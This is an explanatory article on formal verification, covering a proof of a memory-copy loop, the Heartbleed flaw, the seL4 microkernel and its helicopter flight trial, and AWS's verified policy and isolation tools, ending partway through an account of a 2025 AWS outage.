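# Securing software and infrastructure by mathematical proof, and the limits of proof for physical and biological systems

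## What a proof about a program establishes

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system satisfies a written specification in every case that a model of the system covers. Engineers have applied it to programs, chips, communication protocols, and computers that control physical machines such as aircraft and insulin pumps. Its foundations date from the 1960s. In 1969, C. A. R. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gave axioms and rules of inference for deducing what a program will do from its text alone. Hoare expected the benefits of such proofs to outweigh their difficulty one day, since a programming error could lead to a lost spacecraft, a crashed airplane "or a world war." For most of the next half-century, proofs were too expensive for ordinary software, and programmers continued to rely on tests.

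A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. Edsger Dijkstra, another founder of the field, wrote that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them is a proof. But even a finite function can have too many inputs to try. Sixteen bytes of memory can hold 2¹²⁸ different contents, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) writes that, in logicians' terms, a test supports an "exists" claim (there is an input on which the program fails), while a proof supports a "forall" claim.

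### Copying n bytes

A short function can show how to prove a statement about inputs that nobody has tried. The C function memcpy copies n bytes from a source buffer, src, to a destination buffer, dst. A buffer is a fixed-length stretch of memory.

```
copy(dst, src, n):
    i := 0
    while i < n:
        dst[i] := src[i]
        i := i + 1
```

Hoare wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition, and together they form a specification: an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. For the copy function they are:

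- **Precondition:** n ≤ length(src), n ≤ length(dst), and the two buffers share no memory.
- **Postcondition:** for every k from 0 to n − 1, dst[k] equals the value that src[k] had at the start, and no memory other than those n bytes of dst has changed.

The clause that limits what memory a function may change is easy to leave out. On the mailing list of Frama-C, a tool that checks C code against contracts written in its comments, Christoph Weber posted an array-copying function whose postcondition required only that a[k] equal b[k] for every k below n. The code was a proper copying loop, but a function that filled both arrays with zeros would also satisfy the postcondition, and a proof that it did would be valid. Another contract on the list rules this out with one more line, which names the destination as the only memory the function may change.

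Since n can be any number, nobody can check the loop pass by pass. The proof instead uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n, that dst[k] = src[k] for every k below i, and that nothing outside the first n bytes of dst has changed.

At the start i is 0, and there is no k below 0, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds at some i and i < n, so the loop runs once more. The read of src[i] and the write to dst[i] stay inside their buffers because i < n, n ≤ length(src) and n ≤ length(dst). After the write, dst[i] = src[i]. The bytes copied earlier still match, because the write changed only position i of dst and the buffers share no memory. The two buffers now agree on every k below i + 1, and i + 1 ≤ n because i < n, so the invariant holds for i + 1.

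The loop ends when i < n is false. The invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n, and the invariant at i = n is the postcondition. Termination needs a separate argument, because the claim P {Q} R covers only runs that finish. Here the loop does end, because n − i falls by one on each pass. The proof takes a paragraph and covers inputs of every length and content.

*Example*, a documentation page for F*, a language for writing code and proofs together, gives a checked version of the same function. Its precondition requires that both buffers are still allocated ("live"), have the stated length and do not overlap. The programmer supplies the invariant and one small lemma: if two sequences agree on their first i elements and on the next one, they agree on the first i + 1.

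Without the condition n ≤ length(src), exactly one step of the argument fails, the one that keeps the read inside the source buffer. In April 2014, the OpenSSL project announced a fault of this kind, now known as Heartbleed, in a library that web servers use to encrypt traffic (OpenSSL, 2014). The faulty code handled "heartbeats," short messages that one computer sends and the other returns to keep a connection open. Each heartbeat carries some data and a two-byte field giving the data's length. The server read n from that field, made a reply buffer large enough for n bytes, and copied n bytes into it without checking that the heartbeat contained that many. This let a connected computer read up to 64 kilobytes of the other side's memory. CodeQL's *Use of a version of OpenSSL with Heartbleed* reproduces the faulty call, memcpy(bp, pl, payload), where payload is the length that the sender chose.

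Suppose an attacker sends 5 bytes of data and puts 60,000 in the length field. The server makes the destination large enough for 60,000 bytes, but the source holds only 5. The invariant holds for five passes, and then the loop reads src[5], which lies outside the buffer. A real machine keeps copying whatever is next in memory, and the server sends it all back. *Attack of the week* (2014), an analysis from the day after the announcement, listed the server's private keys, the keys of current sessions, and passwords as data that could leak this way.

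The copy function itself was correct, and a proof of it would have succeeded in 2014 because such a proof assumes the precondition. A proof of the code that calls it would have failed, because nothing in that code establishes the precondition. *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, the version of the repair adopted in BoringSSL, Google's variant of the library, makes the program discard any message for which 1 + 2 + n + 16 exceeds the number of bytes received. The message type takes one byte, the length field two, and the padding sixteen. If a message passes this check, at least n + 16 bytes follow the length field, so n ≤ length(src) holds and the proof succeeds.

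### Who checks the proof, and what is left to trust

Proofs of this kind are simple but very long. Hoare needed twelve numbered lines and two lemmas even for a program that divides by repeated subtraction, and called the result "excessively tedious." People who verify real software therefore use computers for much of the work.

One such machine is an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether a logical formula with numbers, strings or arrays can be satisfied. To check a step, a verification tool uses the solver to look for a counterexample. For the read in the copy loop, a counterexample would be whole numbers with i < n, n ≤ length and i ≥ length. None exist, so the read is safe. Without n ≤ length, the solver finds an answer such as i = 5, n = 60,000, length = 5, where the loop reads past the end of the data, as in Heartbleed. Solvers are fast, but the proofs they produce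 for whole programs can be fragile. According to the Lean project (2026), Leonardo de Moura's solver Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but minor edits to the code kept breaking its proofs of entire programs. De Moura began Lean in 2013 to combine automatic and interactive proof.

Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, programs in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs for a computer to check. A proof is machine-checked when a small checking program, often called the kernel, has accepted every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it does not matter if a language model hallucinates a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He therefore predicted in December 2025 that AI would make verification far cheaper and bring it into mainstream software engineering. To show how much labor verification had required,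 he cited seL4, a small operating-system kernel and the classic example of verified software, whose proof took about half a person-day per line of code. He also expected the main difficulty to become writing the specification, since someone must decide whether the proved properties are the ones that matter.

The checker verifies only the reasoning. That reasoning is about a model, a mathematical description of a program, machine or environment, and the model can be wrong. Hoare listed three things a computer might do when a sum is too large for it: never finish the operation, stay at the largest number it can represent, or wrap round to zero. The Heartbleed repair depends on such details. Its check adds 19 to n, which is harmless in the 32-bit arithmetic of an ordinary server. On a machine with 16-bit numbers that wrap round, n = 65,530 would give a sum of 13, and the dangerous message would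 pass the check. The checker would still accept a proof that used the unlimited whole numbers of school arithmetic. Choosing a model is still a problem for C because, according to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, the field has dozens of incompatible formalizations of what C programs mean.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold for the real system: the specification, the models, the checker, and any unverified code or hardware. The Ethereum Foundation lists the trusted base for a Lean verification that concerns RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions. It includes the official description of those instructions, the programs that translated that description and the Rust code's constraints into Lean, and the theorem statements with any axioms behind them. Lean users can look for errors in the checker by running a proof through several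 independently written kernels and comparing the results. Keles explains that one can guard against compiler errors by proving things about the compiled program instead of its source, though one must still trust a model of the processor and of the operating system. Hoare wrote that if someone also proved the compiler and the hardware design correct, confidence in the program would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics."

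### Four guarantees

Keles would like people to name the property that was verified instead of calling software "formally verified." Four properties matter most for security, and each usually takes more work to verify than the one before.

Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. This requirement is nearly the same for every program, so little specification has to be written for each one. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs. However, a proof of memory safety does not show that a program does what it is meant to do, since even a copy function that copies nothing is memory safe.

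A program is functionally correct if it does exactly what its specification describes, as the copy function does under its full postcondition. This protects only against behavior that the specification rules out. For example, a heartbeat server might store every incoming message in the same large buffer and never clear it. If its specification reads "return the first n bytes of the buffer," the server could be memory safe and functionally correct but still return what remains of another visitor's password.

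A system shared by several parties has integrity if no sequence of actions by one party can change data that party has no permission to change. Proving that an operating system is functionally correct shows that each call behaves as specified, but a series of correct calls might still let one party change another's files. An integrity proof rules out every such series, which requires examining the specification itself.

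Confidentiality is the hardest of the four to state, because a leak need not show in any single run of a program. Researchers define it as noninterference: secret data cannot influence what an outsider observes within the model. Take two starting states s and t that agree on everything except the secrets, written s ≈ t, and give both the same inputs from the outsider. The system satisfies noninterference if

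s ≈ t implies observed(s) = observed(t)

for every such pair. Heartbleed fails this test plainly. Two servers that differ only in a stored password can receive the same malicious heartbeat and send back different replies. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* traces that path link by link, from the missing check through the out-of-bounds read to the loss of confidentiality. Much depends on what "observed" includes. If the model records the content of replies and leaves out the time they take, a secret can escape through the timing with the theorem intact. Such a leak, through an effect that the specification does not describe, is a side channel.

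The ranking reflects ambition more than logical dependence. For example, a server that never responds leaks no secrets but is useless. In practice, a verification team proves functional correctness first and builds the other two proofs on it.

### From the program to the world

All four guarantees concern the computer. People usually want something from the world outside it, and Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, worked out the connection on the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo's requirement, R, is that entries never exceed payments. (It compares totals, so that a teacher can insert thirty coins and then send the class through.) The software cannot enforce R directly, because no sensor registers an entry. It receives one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can send two signals of its own,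 lock and unlock. Jackson and Zave therefore looked for a specification S, written only in terms of those four signals, for which

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions, which are claims about the world outside the computer that the proof takes as given. (The paper uses E, for environment, instead of W.) The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone. A separate proof has to show that the program satisfies S.

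For the turnstile, W contains three main facts. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. Nobody can push a locked barrier. A hydraulic damper keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. S requires the software never to unlock the barrier while pushes equal coins, and to lock it within 760 milliseconds after a push uses up the last coin. Together, S, the lock and the damper ensure that pushes never exceed coins. Entries never exceed pushes because the two alternate, starting with a push. Hence entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins, which gives R. Jackson and Zave did not know what the mechanism would do if it received two lock signals in a row, and thought it might break. So S also requires the software to alternate lock and unlock signals, which keeps the turnstile within the behavior W describes.

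In this scheme, we can prove that the program satisfies S and that W and S together imply R. Whether W is true is an empirical question that requires measurements at the zoo's turnstile. If the damper wears out and successive pushes can come 400 milliseconds apart, a second visitor may slip in behind the first without paying. A child who climbs over the barrier enters without any push. In both cases the program still satisfies S and both proofs are still valid, but R is false. W is short for the copy function and mostly concerns the compiler and the chip, while for the turnstile it includes assumptions about mechanical wear and how children behave.

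Proof has become urgent because AI systems now find and exploit software flaws quickly. Hill's *Claude found 10,000 critical bugs in a month* (2026) reports that one unreleased Anthropic model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month, in code that about fifty organizations had agreed to have scanned. AI has also made proofs much easier to produce, as Kleppmann predicted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

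## The seL4 kernel and the helicopter that ran on it

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where code can reach all memory and every device. Other programs run in user mode and can reach only what the kernel has given them, so a fault in the kernel puts everything on the machine at risk. The Linux kernel also contains device drivers, file systems and network code. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that AI agents running an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 separate flaws in it, at about $1,280 each. Every flaw let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

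A microkernel runs as little code as possible in privileged mode. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of C. It runs threads, sets up each program's private memory, passes messages between programs and delivers signals from devices. File systems, drivers and network code run on top of it as ordinary programs. An attacker who exploits a buffer overflow in a Linux file system may gain control of the kernel. On a microkernel, the attacker would control only the file system program, and could ruin files but not read encryption keys in another program's memory.

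This works only if the kernel has no exploitable faults, and small kernels have had them. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels. But a full proof is also feasible for a kernel this small. According to Heiser, one of seL4's creators, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

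A program on seL4 can act on an object only through a capability, which is a reference to the object together with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores the capabilities, so a program cannot forge one. A thread cannot stop another thread without a capability for that thread. Two programs can exchange messages only if one has the right to send to a shared endpoint and the other has the right to receive from it.

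### From the specification down to the machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the same kernel, each more detailed than the last. The abstract specification describes the effect of each operation but not how the kernel achieves it. In its original version, the scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, could pick any thread that was ready. The executable specification adds the algorithm, which goes through the priorities from highest to lowest and takes the first ready thread. The C code implements this algorithm with pointers and linked lists. On some processors, the proof continues to the binary, the machine code that the processor runs.

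Each layer refines the one above it, which means that every behavior of the lower layer is also a behavior of the higher one:

behaviors(binary) ⊆ behaviors(C) ⊆ behaviors(executable specification) ⊆ behaviors(abstract specification)

To prove one of these steps, the team first defined when a state of the lower layer corresponds to a state of the higher layer. For example, a linked list in C corresponds to a plain list of threads if following the pointers gives the same threads in the same order. The team then proved that whenever two states correspond and the lower layer performs an operation, the higher layer can make a move that leaves the new states corresponding too. This is the same invariant argument used for the copy loop, except that the invariant relates the states of two programs.

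Refinement carries properties from the abstract specification down to the binary. Suppose someone proves that no sequence of calls in the specification ever gives a program write access to its neighbor's memory. Every behavior of the binary is also a behavior of the specification, so the binary never gives that access either. People who want to know what seL4 can do can therefore read the specification instead of the C code.

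Confidentiality needs more care, because noninterference compares two runs. A specification might allow a call to return either 0 or 1. Code that returned one bit of another user's password would refine that specification and still leak that bit. Before proving confidentiality, the seL4 team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification wherever a program could observe the result. One of them was the scheduler's freedom to pick any ready thread.

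The last step, from C to binary, removes the need to trust the compiler, GCC. A separate set of tools, including SMT solvers, checks each compiled kernel and proves that its machine code has the meaning the main proof gave to the C. The team did not verify GCC itself, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. C can be interpreted in many ways, and the check also settles which interpretation applies, at least for this program.

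The team finished the proof of functional correctness on July 29, 2009, when it removed the last "sorry," Isabelle's marker for a step without a proof. The kernel then had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann's figure of half a person-day per line of code works out to about 20 person-years. Heiser counts 11 person-years for the proof, excluding the reusable frameworks the team built. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

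Some of the growth came from security theorems. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) explains them using a policy that specifies which components of a system may read from, write to or send messages to which others. The first theorem, authority confinement, guarantees that no component can ever gain a right that the policy does not give it. The integrity theorem limits what each component can change. For example, if component A may only send messages to component B, then A can alter only B's message buffer and the state of B's thread outside itself.

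The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference that permits flows through an intermediary. For example, a policy can let secret text reach the network through an encryption component but not directly. The theorem requires a stricter setup than integrity does, with fixed time slots for each group of components. If one group could finish early and hand over its remaining time, another could learn something from the extra time it received. Until recently, developers had to compile a single schedule into the kernel for the life of the system. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced a verified way to switch between schedules, such as a slower one for start-up and a faster one for normal operation.

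### The project's own list of assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs. The list is short enough to go through, and the project's 2026 release notes show which assumptions have caused problems.

The Arm version of the kernel contains about 340 lines of handwritten assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for accessing hardware directly. The proof assumes that this code is correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault at this low level. When the kernel switched between threads on Arm processors with virtual-machine support, it didn't keep each thread's value for one register separate, so with the right timing one thread could overwrite a value that another was about to read. Verified versions of the kernel also had the fault, because the proof assumes that switching works.

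The boot code is about another 1,200 lines. The theorems apply once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent initial state. If the boot code left some kernel memory open to user programs, the invariants would be false at the start, and the theorems would guarantee nothing that depends on them. The team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, down to a precise executable specification.

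The proof's hardware assumption requires the chip to work as the model describes, which rules out faulty parts, cosmic rays that flip a bit, and deliberate attacks through the chip such as Rowhammer. It also requires the kernel to manage the processor's caches correctly, and the July 2026 release fixed a critical fault in how it did so. A program could map a page of memory, remove the table that the mapping depended on, and then have the kernel clean the cache for that page. The kernel did not check that the page was still mapped, and crashed. The fault was present in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm without virtual-machine support, including the most thoroughly verified one. Only programs with unusually broad capabilities could trigger it, and the project's standard frameworks do not grant those capabilities.

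The assurance is weaker for the kernel's own use of memory than elsewhere in the proof. The team listed by hand the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs and proved that the kernel meets each one, but no checker can verify that the list is complete.

Of the proof's assumptions, the one about direct memory access (DMA) probably matters most to someone building a system. Network cards and disk controllers can copy data into memory without going through the processor, bypassing the hardware that enforces the kernel's boundaries. A driver that runs as an ordinary program could make its network card overwrite the kernel. The proof assumes that no device does this. Developers can meet the assumption by verifying the driver or by using an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits what memory a device can reach. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that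 no verified version of the kernel takes the IOMMU into account, so developers must also trust that it is set up correctly.

The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing side channels, as the Foundation states. One program's memory accesses change what is in the cache, which changes how long the next program waits for its data. If the accesses depend on a secret, the waiting time can reveal it. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) presents work toward a proof that the kernel closes these channels. The proof was still unfinished in June 2026.

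The proof also relies on the consistency of higher-order logic and on Isabelle's checker, though the Foundation considers problems there far less likely than problems with the other assumptions. The record so far supports this. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while every class of unverified code in the kernel has had some. This is the project's account of its own product, but the release notes are consistent with it. The two faults above survived for years in verified versions, and both were in code that the proofs assume is correct. The next release, seL4 17.0.0, followed an audit of that code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the problems. An attacker can also use the list of assumptions to see where faults may remain.

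### The Little Bird trial

From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether formal methods could protect real vehicles. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. It has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the aircraft, and the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as a camera. In the original design, the mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux.

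In 2013, a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the unmodified helicopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that the team broke in within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. The designers had built it to be safe from accidents and had not planned for an attacker.

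Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages, with tools from the researchers. They first put the whole Linux system, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, since an attacker who took over Linux still controlled everything. Next they split the system into several parts with narrow channels between them, so that a break-in at one part no longer gave access to the rest. They rewrote the critical parts (communication with the ground, encryption and mission management) as small programs running directly on seL4, using Ivory, a language that guarantees memory safety. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine, and everyone expected it to have vulnerabilities.

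The last stage was to ask what an attacker could do from inside each part. Someone who controlled the network component could alter or inject packets, but could not forge a command, because the ground link was encrypted and the keys were in a different component. Someone who controlled the camera's virtual machine could send false data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. The flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no proof of correctness. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

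In February 2017 the helicopter took off from Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, and the red team attacked it in flight. The team had all the code and documentation. The researchers had also given it full control of the camera's virtual machine, to simulate a successful break-in. From there, the team tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and steer it into airspace that was off limits for the exercise. A second attack came from an infected USB stick, plugged into the socket that maintenance crews use for the data log. The virus was meant to spread from the logging software through the mission computer and disable the camera.

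Both attacks failed. Klein and colleagues write that the attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, which flew its planned course without the pilot touching the controls. In its final report, the red team said it had found no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the formally verified components, and described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack."

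The trial does not show how much of this success belongs to the proof, because it compared a single large Linux application with a divided system on a verified kernel. Nobody flew the same divided system on an unverified microkernel, and it might have withstood these two attacks just as well. The argument for the proof is that the next attacker may look for a hole in the kernel. Attackers have found such holes in QNX and its competitors, and a flight test cannot rule them out.

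The theorems also did not fully cover the helicopter, which needed the version of seL4 that supports virtual machines. In 2018, Klein and colleagues listed the full set of proofs only for 32-bit Arm without that support. The version with it had only a proof of functional correctness, so the integrity and confidentiality theorems did not cover the kind of kernel that flew. They also acknowledge that the step from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal.

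### Commands that pass every check

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized user may order anything, including a crash, because they thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. They saw no straightforward defense against an attacker who obtains an operator's credentials. Such an attacker could fly the helicopter into a hillside with well-formed, correctly encrypted commands, and every theorem about seL4 would still be true.

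In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement R is that the helicopter goes where its owner wants. The software can ensure only the specification S, that the helicopter obeys only authenticated commands. Getting from S to R requires the domain assumption that whoever holds the key is entitled to it and means no harm. Whether that assumption holds depends on people and on how the ground station guards its keys.

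The team did limit what an attacker can do with each stolen key. The helicopter follows a NATO protocol that gives ground stations different levels of control, so that one may steer the camera and another may set waypoints. Using an automated checker on a model of the system, the team verified that the helicopter ignores commands from a station without the necessary level. A civilian operator could go further and specify that the aircraft must refuse any waypoint outside a permitted area. A proof could cover that rule too, but it would depend on the aircraft having accurate position data, and an attacker may be able to falsify sensor readings. Nobody can stop an enemy from jamming the radio link, so the requirements only specify what the helicopter should do when it loses contact.

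### What is verified in 2026

Only particular versions of seL4, for particular processors, are verified. The table combines the Foundation's list with Proofcraft's announcements up to August 2026. The source for the binary proof on RISC-V is Heiser (2021), *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
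| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | yes | yes (2025) | yes (August 2026) | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (June 2026) | no | no | no |
| 64-bit Intel | yes, except an optimized path for messages | no | no | no |

The 64-bit Arm version in the table closes the helicopter's gap. It is the only version that combines support for virtual machines with both security theorems, although users must still trust the compiler. The mixed-criticality version lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor under strict time limits, which cars need. For example, a control loop might need 20 milliseconds out of every 100, while a network driver may interrupt it only for a few microseconds at a time. Even before it was complete, the attempt to prove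 this version correct exposed several of the faults that the July release fixed.

In configurations outside the table, seL4 can fail much as other kernels do. The same July release fixed a fault in an unverified Intel version with virtual machines. A malicious guest system, working with the program that manages it, could run its own code in the kernel's privileged mode, which the proofs rule out for verified versions. In a talk called *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, June Andronick, Proofcraft's chief executive, warned that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified kernel is not necessarily verified itself.

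All of these proofs are for a single processor core, but most computers now have several. Proofcraft is working on a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, which would let it reuse most of the existing proof. A single kernel shared by several cores would be much harder to verify, because one core could change the kernel's data while another was partway through an operation.

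## Access rules and isolation in Amazon's cloud

The proofs about seL4 took specialists years, and each new version of the kernel needs more of their work. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage over the internet, runs a proof tool called Zelkova that its customers can use without writing any proofs. Zelkova analyzes access policies, the rules for who may do what with a customer's files and machines.

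A policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain people particular actions on particular resources, sometimes only under conditions such as the network a request comes from. AWS refuses a request unless some statement allows it, and a matching "deny" overrides every "allow." One mistake in a policy can open private files to the internet, and there are far too many possible requests to test them all.

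Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how Zelkova turns a policy into a logical formula. Let r be a request, made up of a person, an action, a resource name and so on. If the policy has allow statements A₁ to Aₘ and deny statements D₁ to Dₙ, then

allowed(r) = (A₁(r) or … or Aₘ(r)) and not (D₁(r) or … or Dₙ(r))

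Each part is a simple condition on text or numbers, such as "the name starts with payroll/". An SMT solver can work with such formulas directly.

### Comparing two policies

Suppose a company lets its staff read everything in its payroll storage except salary files, and an administrator decides to tidy up the rule that protects those files. In these rules, a star stands for any text, including none.

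```
Old policy                      New policy
allow read payroll/*            allow read payroll/*
deny  read payroll/salar*       deny  read payroll/salaries/*
```

To find out whether the change gives anyone new access, Zelkova asks the solver for a request r such that

new(r) and not old(r)

The new policy allows r only if the action is "read" and the name starts with payroll/. The old policy refuses such a request only if the name starts with payroll/salar. So the solver must find a name that starts with payroll/salar but not with payroll/salaries/. One answer is payroll/salary-2026.csv, which every employee could now read. A real solver might return payroll/salar, the shortest answer. There may be no file with that name today, but the policy will also apply to files created later.

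The administrator can also ask the reverse question, whether the old policy allowed any request that the new one refuses. Such a request would need a name that starts with payroll/salaries/ but not with payroll/salar, which is impossible. The solver reports that the formula has no solution, which proves that the new policy allows every request the old one allowed.

Policies contain no loops, so nobody has to supply an invariant. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly, but most policies are short and the solver usually answers quickly.

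The specification was the harder part to automate because few customers could write one. In *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), Neha Rungta of AWS explains that the company stopped asking them to. It instead offers ready-made questions that nearly everyone wants answered, such as whether anyone outside the customer's account can reach a resource. Since November 2023, customers have also been able to run the comparison above as a standard check before a new policy takes effect. Backes and colleagues put Zelkova's use at many millions of calls a day in 2018. Rungta reported in 2022 that daily solver calls had grown from a thousand to a billion in five years.

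A new policy can pass such a comparison and still let the whole internet read the salary files, if the old policy already did. The result also depends on the formula matching what AWS does when a request arrives. A separate program, the authorization engine, decides whether to allow each request, and it does this about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2024), by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS spent four years replacing the engine with one that it had proved correct against a specification. Customers relied on the old engine's behavior, so the team checked that the specification agreed with it by comparing the two on 10¹⁵ real requests. They used testing for this step because no document existed from which to prove what the old engine was supposed to do.

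### Cedar

AWS designed a second policy language, Cedar, for rules inside customers' own applications, such as who may edit a shared document. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they left out features that would have made policies hard to analyze. As a result, the translation of policies into logic is sound and complete, meaning that if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists, and any counterexample it finds is real.

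A Cedar rule can refer to a folder as a group of files, so the payroll administrator could forbid access to everything in the "salaries" folder without matching names. That removes the spelling problem, but the application must specify which files are in the folder. If it leaves one out, the rule will not protect that file.

The team modeled Cedar in Lean and proved, among other theorems, that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides every "permit." However, Cedar skips any rule that produces an error during evaluation. If a developer forbids access to documents marked confidential but misspells the name of the field that holds the mark, Cedar skips the rule, and a more general "permit" gives the reader access. Cedar therefore has a validator, which compares rules with a description of the application's data and would reject the misspelled one. The team also proved that rules that pass the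 validator cannot fail in this way, although a few other errors, such as a number growing too large, remain possible.

All these theorems are about the Lean model, but customers run a separate program written in Rust. The team connects the two by testing them on the same randomly generated policies, data and requests. Any difference in their results points to a fault in one of them. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and that random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. Testing provides a weaker link than the one in seL4, where a proof connects the specification to the C code, but it lets programmers keep writing ordinary Rust and change it often.

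### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Access policies would do little to protect customers' data if one customer's program could read another's memory directly. AWS runs virtual machines from different customers on the same physical computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In December 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a verified component for this job. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) presented it to researchers as a significant use of machine-checked proof in production. AWS has since made it available on all machines with its Graviton5 processor.

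The design resembles a microkernel's. According to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*, the existing hypervisor still creates virtual machines, schedules them and moves them between computers. The engine checks and controls every action involving a customer's virtual machine. If an attacker took over the large hypervisor and asked the engine to put a page of customer A's memory into customer B's machine, the engine should refuse. The engine is also meant to keep out AWS's own operators.

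In slides from a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) says it proved, in 330,000 lines of Isabelle, that the engine is memory safe and functionally correct, that no information flows between virtual machines without authorization, and that the engine never "panics," Rust's term for stopping in an emergency. A crash in the engine could stop every customer's virtual machines on the computer. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the summary of a tutorial for researchers, calls the approach "total verification." In this field, "total" normally means that the proof also covers termination.

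*Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof assistant, calls the engine "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor." This description is too broad, because the hypervisor that handles scheduling and migration has no such proof. The engine is the verified part, and it must prevent a fault in the rest of the system from leaking data. Users must also trust the Rust compiler, because AWS reasons about memory safety at the level of the language, and the processor, because hardware can leak data between customers in ways the language does not describe.

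### The outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, many services in AWS's US-East-1 region, in Northern Virginia, stopped working. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted over 15 hours and names Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the companies affected. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when several processes happen to act in a particular order. No customer had broken through the isolation between machines.

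DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. The machines behind the name change constantly, so AWS updates the directory automatically. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently. Each takes the latest plan and applies it to one DynamoDB address after another. An Enactor checks only once, before it begins, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own.

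Suppose Enactor A starts on plan 100, passes the check and then runs into long delays. Meanwhile the Planner keeps producing plans, and Enactor B applies plan 145 everywhere. As B begins its clean-up, A reaches the main DynamoDB address and replaces plan 145 with plan 100. B's clean-up then deletes plan 100 because it is so old, which leaves the address with no machines. Every program that looked up DynamoDB under that name failed to connect. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it by hand.

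To exclude this, an engineer would have to specify that every address always has an existing plan with at least one machine in it. This is easy to write down, and trying to prove it leads to the fault. Clean-up must never delete a plan that is in use, but it looks only at a plan's age. Age is a safe guide only if a second invariant holds:

the number of the plan in use at an address never goes down

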